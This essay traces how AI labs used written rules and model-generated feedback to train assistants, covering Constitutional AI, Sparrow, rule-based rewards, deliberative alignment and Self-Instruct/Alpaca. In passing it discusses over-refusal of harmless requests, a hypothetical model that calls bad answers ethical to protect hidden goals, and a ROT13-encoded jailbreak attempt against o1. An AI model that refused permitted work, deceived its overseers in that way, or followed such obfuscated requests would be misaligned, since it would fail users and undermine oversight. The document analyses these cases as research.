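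Constitutional AI uses what a language model already knows about ethics to change how it behaves. That knowledge does not change behavior by itself, so a model can write a decent essay on why racism is wrong and still give racist answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post about the paper, uses this distinction to explain why a model can improve by learning from its own judgments, even though the process may seem like perpetual motion.

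The same post argues that this would not solve alignment. A model that already had goals of its own to protect could call a bad answer ethical, or revise it in a way that served those goals. Bai and colleagues similarly write that AI supervision may work for very capable systems if the supervisor's abilities keep up and the supervisor itself stays aligned. Their experiments did not test either condition, and they used a task where crowdworkers could judge the answers well.

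### Four reasons for the method

Bai and colleagues list four motives:

- to study ways for AI to help supervise other AI
- to train a harmless assistant that is not evasive
- to make the principles behind its behavior more transparent
- to work faster, since changing the goal would no longer require new human labels

If human labels were free and instant, the last of these motives would disappear. The problem of evasive answers might also shrink a good deal, since Anthropic had already written better instructions for its crowdworkers. Transparency would still be a concern, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what they teach a model. The first motive would also remain, and it is the only one that belongs to scalable oversight.

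The researchers wanted to use less human labor, but presented this mainly as a way to improve supervision. Their stated goal was to make human supervision more efficient and targeted, not to eliminate it. They also warned that developers who need less human feedback might release systems that people have not properly observed, and that the method would make it easier to deliberately train harmful models.

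This interest in using human feedback sparingly went back at least a year. Askell and colleagues had called human feedback complex and potentially costly, and they tried to reduce the amount needed by first training preference models on public data, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit. Their contractors also barely distinguished a 13-billion-parameter model from a 52-billion-parameter one. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two models were equally capable, and attributed the result to the contractors' simple instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

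Anthropic emphasized cost more when it addressed policymakers. Its April 2023 memo, *Constitutional AI*, states that the method makes alignment cheaper, which gives developers an incentive to adopt it. So the company expected others to copy the method for a reason that had little to do with supervising advanced AI. The memo also points out that crowdworkers no longer have to read as much offensive material.

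### From amplification and debate to a constitution

The paper's citations and people connect it to oversight research. Bai and colleagues cite iterated amplification and debate as specific proposals for scaling supervision, and they thank Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both, for discussions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a closer link because he co-wrote both proposals and the Constitutional AI paper. Anthropic's announcement page, *Constitutional AI* (2022), lists the paper under alignment research.

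Amodei explained the reasoning in an interview, *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). He argued that the best solutions to safety problems almost always involve AI, because judging whether an AI system is safe is one of the tasks AI gets better at. He thought theoretical safety research done apart from AI development had not been very successful.

According to the paper's list of contributions, Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, developed the main ideas in discussion with Bai, Askell and Kadavath. Bai then developed the method further and carried out most of the experiments. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation between the company's co-founders, one remembers the constitution as one of Anthropic's first big research ideas. Another, apparently Kaplan, recalls that he and Amodei had talked about it for a while. He says the first versions were complicated,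 and that the team then simplified them by relying on the fact that models are good at multiple-choice exams.

If the co-founders remember correctly, the idea behind stage two may be older than OpenAI's critique paper, since Anthropic was founded in 2021. But they were speaking years later, and "the start of Anthropic" is not a precise date. They also described written principles and multiple-choice judgments, not critiques, so it is unclear whether critiques were part of the plan from the beginning or were added after others had published on them.

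### The "very similar" methods

Bai and colleagues cite three earlier papers on self-critique and natural-language feedback, whose methods they call "very similar" to their own supervised first stage. One is the OpenAI critique paper, and the other two differ greatly from each other.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) used almost the same sequence of steps, but people wrote the feedback. The researchers, most of them at New York University, commented on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A model wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and a program kept the one whose meaning was closest to the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions the program had kept. Human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones about 51% of the time, compared with 44% when GPT-3 was fine-tuned on the unrevised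 summaries.

Scheurer and colleagues argued that a comparison gives a model little information about what people want, and that a written comment gives it more. Their method is partly about making better use of human effort, but the stated goal is to bring models in line with human preferences, so it counts as alignment research in the broad sense. Ethan Perez, the paper's last author, also co-wrote the Constitutional AI paper, as did Sam Bowman, whom Scheurer and colleagues thank for advice. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Anthropic's first stage differs from this method mainly in that the model writes the comments.

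The third precedent is much less similar to Constitutional AI. *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a sentence of ethical advice could stop a model from answering with a stereotype. In one story, an atheist gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist, and the question is who sneaked across the border illegally. Nothing in the story points to either man, so a model that followed advice against religious prejudice should rate both answers equally.

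The models hardly responded to the advice. After training on a few thousand examples about religion, one of them learned to follow new advice on that subject, but this ability transferred only partly to ethnicity and almost not at all to gender. Zhao and colleagues presented the task as a challenge in language understanding, inspired by the "advice taker", a hypothetical machine that John McCarthy described around 1960. Their models did not criticize or revise anything, but their work shares with Anthropic's the idea of steering a model with written principles. That idea could evidently arise without oversight research.

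Both papers suggest that this idea became practical only once models were good enough to follow instructions of this kind. In a simple test, Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest models, with about 175 billion parameters, got it exactly right in 36% to 39% of cases, while the next size down did so in less than 9%. Several groups got access to sufficiently capable models at about the same time.

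### What Anthropic added

Much of the method came from earlier work, and some of that work had nothing to do with oversight:

| Part of the method | Earlier source | Purpose of that work |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model and reinforcement learning | RLHF | Alignment |
| Helpful, honest and harmless as goals | Askell and colleagues | Alignment |
| Revising from written feedback, then fine-tuning | Scheurer and colleagues | Learning human preferences |
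| Critiques written by a model | OpenAI's critique models | Scalable oversight |
| A few worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 research at OpenAI, 2020 | General capability |
| Chain-of-thought | Research mainly at Google, 2021–2022 | Better reasoning |

The worked examples, a technique known as few-shot prompting, helped in both stages. Without them, the assistant sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. For chain-of-thought, the researchers used an instruction to think step by step that other researchers had published earlier in 2022.

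Safety and capability research overlapped here, because several people worked on both. Amodei, Kaplan and Askell had all co-written the GPT-3 paper. In the co-founders' conversation, one of them says that they scaled up language models because the earlier ones were not smart enough for RLHF. That may well have been their own motive, but OpenAI had other reasons to build GPT-3, and Google did not develop chain-of-thought for supervising AI models.

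The most important addition was to use a model's comparisons as the source of reward, which none of the earlier critique methods had done. Lambert calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. There may have been earlier uses, since companies do not publish everything they try.

Anthropic called this part of the method RLAIF, although its own policy memo uses the name for self-critique and revision, which belong to the stage without reinforcement learning. The *Astral Codex Ten* post, published a month later, summarizes only the rewriting stage and leaves out the comparisons.

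DeepMind had already used written rules for Sparrow, a chatbot it described a few months earlier, but people judged whether the model had broken them. In Constitutional AI, a model applied the principles, so a developer could change a sentence and generate a new set of labels. The researchers described their choice of the original principles as "fairly ad hoc", and many were nearly identical. Using more principles made the revised answers more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores. Anthropic has since replaced the principles with a document of more than 20,000 words. In the podcast *Claude’s Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Askell says a model still uses the text in the same two ways, to write training examples and to decide which of two answers deserves the higher reward.

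## Written rules as reward at DeepMind and OpenAI

Like Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI trained chatbots on written rules. DeepMind described one in September 2022, three months before the Constitutional AI paper, and OpenAI used a related method for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The evidence suggests that the companies came up with the idea partly on their own and partly by copying one another. If they had only copied, one group might deserve most of the credit, but to the extent that they worked separately, the idea probably depended more on having good enough models than on any one group.

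### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, answered factual questions and could search Google for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wanted feedback more specific than a choice between two answers. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and asked people about one rule at a time. They based the rules on research into the harms of language models and consulted a lawyer about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice.

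The training worked like this:

1. A paid participant read one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation.
2. The same participant then recorded whether Sparrow had broken it.
3. A copy of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, learned to predict these verdicts. It read the conversation and the text of the rule, then answered yes or no.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded Sparrow for following the rules and for scoring well with a separate preference model.

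One model could cover all 23 of Sparrow's rules because it read each rule as text. But the model had learned from human judgments, so Sparrow used AI feedback only as ordinary RLHF does.

Language models did take over some of the question writing. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a DeepMind paper from February 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions meant to provoke another into offensive replies, then used a classifier to detect those replies. Glaese and colleagues prompted Chinchilla to write hostile questions in a similar way and added them to Sparrow's training.

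When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training only on preferences had made the chatbot more popular but also more likely to break rules. Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. One likely reason is that Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules out of concern for the participants' well-being.

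Combining many rules with a preference score is harder than it sounds. At its best, Sparrow wrote eight candidate answers and chose the one with the highest value of:

score = sigmoid(r − average r) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the preference score and each p is the estimated probability that the answer follows one of the n rules. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a dull answer has an average preference score and a probability of 0.9 on every rule. Its total is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A more appealing answer scores one point above average but has a probability of 0.1 on one rule and 0.9 on the others. Its total is about 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.60, so it ranks higher even though it very likely breaks a rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward used a plain average over the rules, which dilutes a single violation in much the same way.

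Sparrow counts as oversight research because Glaese and colleagues present it as a starting point for aligning models and suggest adding debate later. The last author, Geoffrey Irving, also co-wrote the debate proposal. But written rules for chatbots were not unique to DeepMind's alignment researchers. Glaese and colleagues write that their rules resemble the safety objectives for LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot. LaMDA's developers had also collected labels for individual rules, though they did not use reinforcement learning.

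### GPT-4 as the grader of GPT-4

OpenAI replaced the human verdicts with GPT-4's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks and safety training, describes "rule-based reward models", which OpenAI did not train on labels. Each is a zero-shot classifier, meaning that GPT-4 follows written instructions without worked examples. It reads an answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the user's prompt, then picks the rubric option that best describes the answer. That choice determines an extra reward during reinforcement learning, added to the ordinary reward model's score.

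The method was meant to fix a problem with RLHF. OpenAI's instructions to its contractors had not covered every case, and early versions of GPT-4 gave some dangerous advice while refusing harmless requests. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version refused because it treated them as an illegal or harmful product. With the classifiers, OpenAI could reward refusals of prompts it knew were harmful and answers to prompts it knew were safe. It also had models rewrite harmful prompts into similar but acceptable ones, then used the classifiers to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

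The rubrics are very specific. The one for refusals has 18 options, and the best refusal may contain only an apology starting with "I" and a statement that the assistant can't help. It must not give reasons, mention safety or use the word "we". In the published example, GPT-4 put "My apologies, but I'm unable to assist with that" in this category, although the sentence starts with "My". GPT-4 also gave the letter of its chosen option before explaining it, so the explanation could not have improved the choice.

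Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant that explains its objections to a harmful request. OpenAI wanted a different kind of answer, and its rubric counts an explanation of why a request is bad as a "partial refusal", along with evasive answers.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety work on the model, so it does not show how much the classifiers contributed.

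### Did OpenAI cite Constitutional AI?

OpenAI describes its technique as related to the work of Glaese and Perez. This fairly describes where its parts came from, since Perez and colleagues used a classifier to judge a chatbot's replies, and Glaese and colleagues turned judgments about rules into reward. Glaese, McAleese and Irving worked on both papers.

That sentence does not mention Constitutional AI, but the system card cites both the Constitutional AI paper and the Sparrow paper where it first mentions rule-based reward models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same method in nearly the same words, but its reference list includes the two DeepMind papers and not Constitutional AI, so anyone who read only the report would think that OpenAI had drawn on DeepMind alone.

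The citation is weaker evidence than it looks. The card now on OpenAI's website mentions DALL-E 3, an image model released months after GPT-4, so OpenAI has revised the card since GPT-4's launch and may have added the citation later. The same reference number appears under a chart of factual accuracy, where OpenAI seems to have meant to cite an earlier Anthropic paper.

The dates don't settle the matter either. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since August 2022 and was still producing new versions in March 2023. It could have built the classifiers before Anthropic's paper appeared or in the three months afterwards.

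OpenAI's method for reducing false statements also resembles Constitutional AI, though OpenAI gives no source for it. GPT-4 wrote an answer, listed the statements it had made up and rewrote the answer without them. It then checked the new version and repeated the process up to five times if it found more. OpenAI used each original answer and its corrected version as a comparison for training the reward model. This combines the two halves of Constitutional AI, but OpenAI's own critique models had already been used to revise summaries, so the revision part need not have come from Anthropic.

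The stronger link is to OpenAI's alignment team. The technical report calls the whole system a "model-assisted safety pipeline" and cites a 2022 essay on OpenAI's approach to alignment research by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, who had proposed recursive reward modeling at DeepMind, co-led alignment for GPT-4 and is also listed as having worked on refusals.

### Rule-Based Rewards, step by step

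OpenAI published a more detailed version of the method in 2024, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Mu, Helyar and colleagues begin by explaining that it is hard to get people to apply a detailed policy. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake, or changing the policy, often means paying for new labels.

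Their method breaks the policy into small questions:

1. A policy assigns each kind of request a type of response. The assistant should refuse briefly, refuse with sympathy (for example, when a user mentions self-harm) or comply.
2. The researchers write propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language".
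3. Rules state which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. For a brief refusal, an answer that refuses without judging the user is ideal, one that refuses and judges the user is less good, and one that complies is unacceptable.
4. A language model, the grader, reads each answer and gives the probability that each proposition is true.
5. A program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. It then adds this sum to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

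The total reward is:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a probability from the grader, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. The program finds the weights from pairs of answers whose correct order is already known from the rules. For each pair, it reduces this loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the helpfulness model gives the instructions 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point. The loss is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If the program gives "refuses" a weight of 1.5 and "complies" a weight of −2, and the grader is certain about both, the refusal rises to 2.5 points and the instructions fall to 1. The refusal now leads by 1.5 points, so the loss is zero. Sparrow's fixed formula did not guarantee that breaking an important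 rule would lower an answer's score by more than its popularity raised it, and Mu and colleagues name the fitted weights as one of their improvements on that formula.

Models wrote nearly all the data, which consisted of about 6,700 prompts with four answers each, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the harmful content. The researchers labeled 518 answers themselves and used them to adjust the grader's instructions. By their count, DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations for Sparrow.

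The grader had to be a strong model. The smallest model the researchers tried judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time, no better than guessing, while the largest was right 94% of the time. They also found that a model trained only to be helpful was more precise at recognizing disallowed content, so they used one as the grader.

### What the F1 score shows

Mu and colleagues combined safety (how often a model refuses unsafe requests) and usefulness (how often it complies with safe ones) in an F1 score:

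F1 = 2 × safety × usefulness / (safety + usefulness)

A model that refuses everything scores zero because its usefulness is zero. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels.

But a model trained only to be helpful, with none of this safety data, scored 95.8. The human labels had made the assistant very safe but much too cautious, which lowered its F1 score below the helpful-only model's. The model trained with rules scored only 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only model, so most of its 5.4-point advantage over human feedback came from avoiding unnecessary refusals. F1 also weights safety and usefulness equally, which a company worried about dangerous answers might not want. As in Anthropic's comparison with its older assistant, better instructions might have helped the human labelers a good deal.

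Mu and colleagues call Constitutional AI the most prominent method that uses AI feedback. They argue that principles such as choosing the less harmful answer leave the model to decide what is harmful, whereas a company with a product needs detailed control over what its assistant refuses and how. They also object that Anthropic used the AI's judgments to train a preference model, which may lose some of the detail in the rules. OpenAI's grader instead contributes to the reward directly. The headline scores don't include a constitutional model trained for comparison, so they don't show how much either difference matters.

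OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a post announcing the research, states that the company had used such rewards since GPT-4's launch more than a year earlier, including for GPT-4o mini. The alignment team's method had become a way to enforce product policy, and the post emphasizes its speed, low cost and the ease of changing a rule. The post also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight, and notes that rules are harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

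### Deliberative alignment: the assistant learns the rules

In all these methods, a judge applies the rules, and the assistant has to work out the policy from the judge's verdicts on many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a way to teach the assistant the text of the policy as well. The method is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI used it for its o-series, including o1.

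1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy. It reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A reward model that can also read the policy filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model on them. The model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it.
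5. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

In one example, a user wrote a request in ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and told the model not to print the decoded text. The message asked how to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police could not trace them to the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it and went through the policy on helping people break the law. It then refused.

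OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. However, o1 was also a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety training.

OpenAI calls deliberative alignment the first approach to teach a model the text of its safety rules directly, but parts of the method were older. Anthropic had used a technique called context distillation to train its early assistant to behave as though it could still see a prompt that had been removed. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, another post on *Astral Codex Ten*, sums up OpenAI's method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". That is roughly right, although Anthropic had already tried chain-of-thought in the model that compared answers. OpenAI's addition was to have the assistant itself reason about the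 rules while answering a user.

Other researchers soon adopted the idea. OpenAI had not released the policies or data they needed, so *STAR-1* (2025) presents a small public dataset for training reasoning models in this way. The researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior back to the base model.

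It is less clear how much of the method remains in OpenAI's newest models. The *GPT-5 System Card* names "safe-completions" as the company's latest approach to safety training and says all GPT-5 models used it. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) credits new training techniques for the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. These techniques could build on deliberative alignment or replace parts of it.

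### How separate the inventions were

The methods differ mainly in what applies the rules and how its judgment reaches the assistant:

| Method | What applies the written rules | How the assistant learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, September 2022 | A classifier trained on human verdicts | Average rule score, added to a preference score |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | A prompted model that compares two answers | Score from a preference model trained on the comparisons |
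| GPT-4, March 2023 | A prompted model that picks an option from a rubric | Extra reward |
| Rule-Based Rewards, 2024 | A prompted model that judges many propositions | Weighted sum, added to a helpfulness score |
| Deliberative alignment, December 2024 | A reward model that reads the policy, and the assistant itself | Training examples and reward |

OpenAI probably drew on earlier research when it used rules as a source of reward, since it names DeepMind's Sparrow as related work. DeepMind had in turn borrowed Anthropic's division of good behavior into helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but replaced honesty with correctness.

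The case for separate invention is stronger for the next step, replacing human verdicts about harm with a prompted model's. Anthropic and OpenAI published quite different versions of this within about three months of each other. A team copying Anthropic would probably have asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers, because comparisons fit into RLHF without changes. OpenAI instead graded single answers against a rubric, as Sparrow's rule model did, and then had to work out how to combine two kinds of reward. Most likely, OpenAI started from Sparrow and found that GPT-4 could do the classifier's job without the labels. Anthropic's paper may have encouraged it, but the citation doesn't establish that.

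The two groups were connected, however. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and alignment researchers were involved in both projects. That the two groups reached similar methods at about the same time is therefore only weak evidence that a company without an alignment team would have done so.

Better evidence comes from how companies already managed their human labelers. Mu and colleagues point out that anyone who hires people to label safety data has to write detailed rules and examples for them, and that the same text works well as instructions for a language model. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to apply its content policies when it built moderation filters, a task that many internet companies have. Once a model could follow such a policy accurately, a company could try it as a labeler without any theory of scalable oversight.

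## Self-Instruct and Alpaca: training data written by models

While Anthropic and OpenAI were replacing people who judged answers, university researchers still lacked the thousands of varied tasks with good answers that they needed to teach a language model to follow instructions. OpenAI had its own collection but kept it private. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model write both the tasks and the answers. They published the paper on December 20, 2022, five days after Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper.

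Self-Instruct and Alpaca produced synthetic instruction data, meaning tasks and answers that are written by a model and used to train a model. Public collections written by people already existed, but they were expensive to expand and consisted mostly of standard research exercises, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

### Growing 52,000 tasks from 175

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one example. They used GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, to write more:

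1. New tasks. A program drew eight tasks from the pool, normally six written by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier. It numbered them under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks", and GPT-3 continued the list from number nine.
2. Sorting. GPT-3 read 31 sorted examples and decided whether each new task was a classification task, one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Inputs and answers. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input, such as a paragraph to search for country names, and then the answer. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then an input to match. In the usual order its examples were lopsided. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
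4. Filtering. A program discarded near-duplicates and obvious failures, added the remaining tasks to the pool and started again.

To find near-duplicates, the program used ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. In its usual form, for two instructions of m and n words:

ROUGE-L = 2 × L / (m + n)

L is the number of words in the longest series that occurs in both instructions in the same order, even with other words in between. For example, "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the sea" share six words in order, so they score 12/13, or 0.92. The program kept a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool, so it would reject the second instruction if the first were in the pool. But "Rank these countries by population" and "Sort the following nations by number of inhabitants" share only the word "by" and score 0.15, so the program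 would keep both, although they describe almost the same task.

Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, at a cost of about $600. GPT-3 was evidently much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92% had a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% met all three criteria.

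### What GPT-3 learned from its own writing

Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on all of this data, including the bad examples. They tested it on 119 research tasks and scored its answers from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which compares them with reference answers. The training raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which had learned from human-written data, scored 40.8.

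A model can't gain much knowledge from its own writing, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to treat a prompt as a request. Before the training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have. The score on these tasks also leveled off after a few hundred instructions.

The researchers also wrote 252 tasks that were more practical, such as composing emails, and two of them rated the answers. They judged the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3 trained on its own examples to be only five percentage points lower than that of the same InstructGPT. They describe that version, text-davinci-001, as trained on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning. Later versions were more capable. The small gap suggests that GPT-3's own examples could roughly replace human demonstrations, but it does not show whether a model could replace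 the people who compared answers.

### The same idea a day earlier

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), from Tel Aviv University and Meta, presented almost the same idea one day before Self-Instruct. The researchers started with only 15 examples, which a person could write in about an hour. They showed a model three examples at a time and had it write a fourth. They used random sampling to make the tasks varied, but turned it off for the answers to make them more accurate. This gave them 68,478 examples, which they expanded to 240,670 by having a model rephrase the instructions.

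Unnatural Instructions reports that 56.5% of a sample of 200 of its examples were correct, close to the figure for Self-Instruct. It estimates a cost of about two cents per example in the original set, compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one. It also compares copies of an 11-billion-parameter model trained on either synthetic data or the same amount of human-written data. The synthetic data gave better results on a test of basic language skills (42.0 against 34.6) and slightly worse ones on a test drawn from the same collection as the human-written data (51.9 against 54.0).

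Unlike Wang's group, Honovich and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. To see how much this mattered, they had different models write 2,000 examples and compared the results of training on them. The trained model scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, and 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote both.

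That last result seems to conflict with Self-Instruct, where untuned GPT-3 wrote everything and the method still worked. The prompts probably explain the difference. Honovich's group gave GPT-3 a task and the word "Output:", and it often began with the right answer and then rambled. Wang's group showed it complete examples first and cut it off when it started another task. A model that already followed instructions made the method easier but wasn't essential.

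### Augmentation, self-training and distillation

Neither paper cites Constitutional AI, which is unsurprising because they were published within days of it. But the May 2023 version of *Self-Instruct* still doesn't cite it, even though it cites other work from that spring. *Self-Instruct* instead compares its method with three older kinds of research.

Data augmentation expands a dataset with altered or machine-written examples. By 2021, researchers had used language models to generate whole datasets, but each dataset covered one known task, such as answering questions. Wang's and Honovich's groups had the model invent the tasks as well.

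In self-training, a model labels unlabeled data and then trains on those labels. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper that came out two months before *Self-Instruct*, applied this to reasoning. For each question, a model with 540 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions, and a program picked the most common final answer. The model then trained on all the solutions that reached that answer.

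In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, then tips 20%. Two sample solutions give $108. A third leaves out the appetizer and gives $96. The program keeps the first two solutions and drops the third because $108 is the majority answer, so it doesn't need to be given the correct answer.

On a set of school math problems, the model's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, both measured with a majority vote at test time. The method works because an answer that most solutions agree on is usually right, while a wrong answer that wins the vote tends to do so narrowly. But it needs questions whose answers a program can count, which excludes requests such as writing a poem. Huang and colleagues mostly used questions written by people, but they also tried having the model write new ones.

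Both *Self-Instruct* and the Constitutional AI paper cite this work only as related research, so it is at most a shared influence. Still, it shows that the idea of a model improving on its own output was already circulating outside oversight research.

The third related method is distillation, in which one model, usually smaller, learns to imitate another's outputs. Wang and colleagues describe Self-Instruct as distillation in which the teacher and the student are the same model. They also tried a better teacher, using a later InstructGPT model to rewrite all the answers, and GPT-3's results in the human evaluation improved by a further 10%. Researchers at Stanford soon built a model using that variation.

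### Alpaca, for less than $600

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* to give academics an assistant they could study, because no easily available model came close to OpenAI's. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could download and train. The Stanford team took the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct, simplified the pipeline and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write about 52,000 tasks with answers for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the data took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

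Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small and covered only single requests, and it probably overstated Alpaca's ability, because a model can copy a good style more easily than knowledge. Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher, and it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania when the capital is Dodoma. Like its teacher, it wrote shorter answers than ChatGPT.

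Taori and colleagues released the data and the recipe but banned commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models to develop competitors. They later took the public demo down, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. By then, anyone could repeat the experiment for a few hundred dollars. In a LessWrong discussion, *Alpaca a strong open source instruction following model*, one commenter expected models to write datasets that would have been too expensive to buy from people, and worried that such data could "drift away from humanity".

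### Replacing writers, not judges

Self-Instruct and Constitutional AI replaced people in different jobs, though later papers have grouped them as similar work. Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca replaced the people who wrote tasks and answers. They used simple programs for filtering, and none used a model to decide which of two answers was better. Wang and colleagues suggested that later projects could add a judging step by hiring people or training a reward model to select better examples.

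*Self-Instruct: Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions* is better classed as evaluation and data work than as alignment research. Wang and colleagues use "aligning" to mean getting a model to follow instructions, and they cite the cost and limited variety of human-written data and the secrecy around OpenAI's data as their reasons for the work. Their funding came from the US military's research agencies and the Allen Institute for AI. *Unnatural Instructions* also fits better under evaluation and data work, since it presents its data as a cheaper alternative to crowdsourcing.

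That does not make this work independent of alignment research, however. InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's alignment team, was the model that Wang's group tried to match. Two of the three projects also took their answers from its successors:

| Project | Model that wrote the answers | How OpenAI had trained that model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | Text prediction only |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | Human demonstrations and highly scored model answers |
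| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | RLHF |

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the training of both text-davinci models. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* cites Jan Leike of OpenAI's alignment team, who said text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preferences but was not fundamentally more capable. Alpaca's developers did not hire anyone to compare answers, but their teacher model had been trained on human comparisons. Alpaca therefore indirectly inherited some of the results of human feedback.

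Without RLHF, Alpaca would probably have had a worse teacher, but its method would still have been available. Google researchers and others had been training models on collections of written instructions since 2021, without human comparisons of model outputs. Self-Instruct worked without a tuned teacher, and Unnatural Instructions worked with one that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

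Anthropic was also using models to write tasks. A model wrote 140,335 hostile prompts for the first stage of Constitutional AI, and Anthropic generated another 965,442 prompts for reinforcement learning, nearly half of them ordinary requests for help. DeepMind had done something similar earlier that year. Researchers in both alignment and synthetic data were therefore showing a model some tasks and asking it for more, and both groups probably got the practice from OpenAI's GPT-3 research.

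The two lines of work have one personal link, which runs from the universities to Anthropic. Daniel Khashabi co-wrote both *Self-Instruct* and the 2021 paper on ethical advice that Anthropic named among the precedents for its critique stage. The link does little to explain where Self-Instruct came from, since the 2021 paper did not generate any training tasks.

### From instructions to working environments

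The Self-Instruct method is still in use. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares it with other ways of generating training environments for agents. An environment consists of a setting where an agent can act, such as a folder of code, and tests that score the result. Environments take many more tokens (short pieces of text) to generate than written instructions do. At OpenAI's 2022 prices, the $600 spent on Self-Instruct paid for about 30 million tokens, or fewer than 600 per instruction. The methods in *Envs-FORGE* used between 23,000 and 29,000 tokens for each environment that passed verification.

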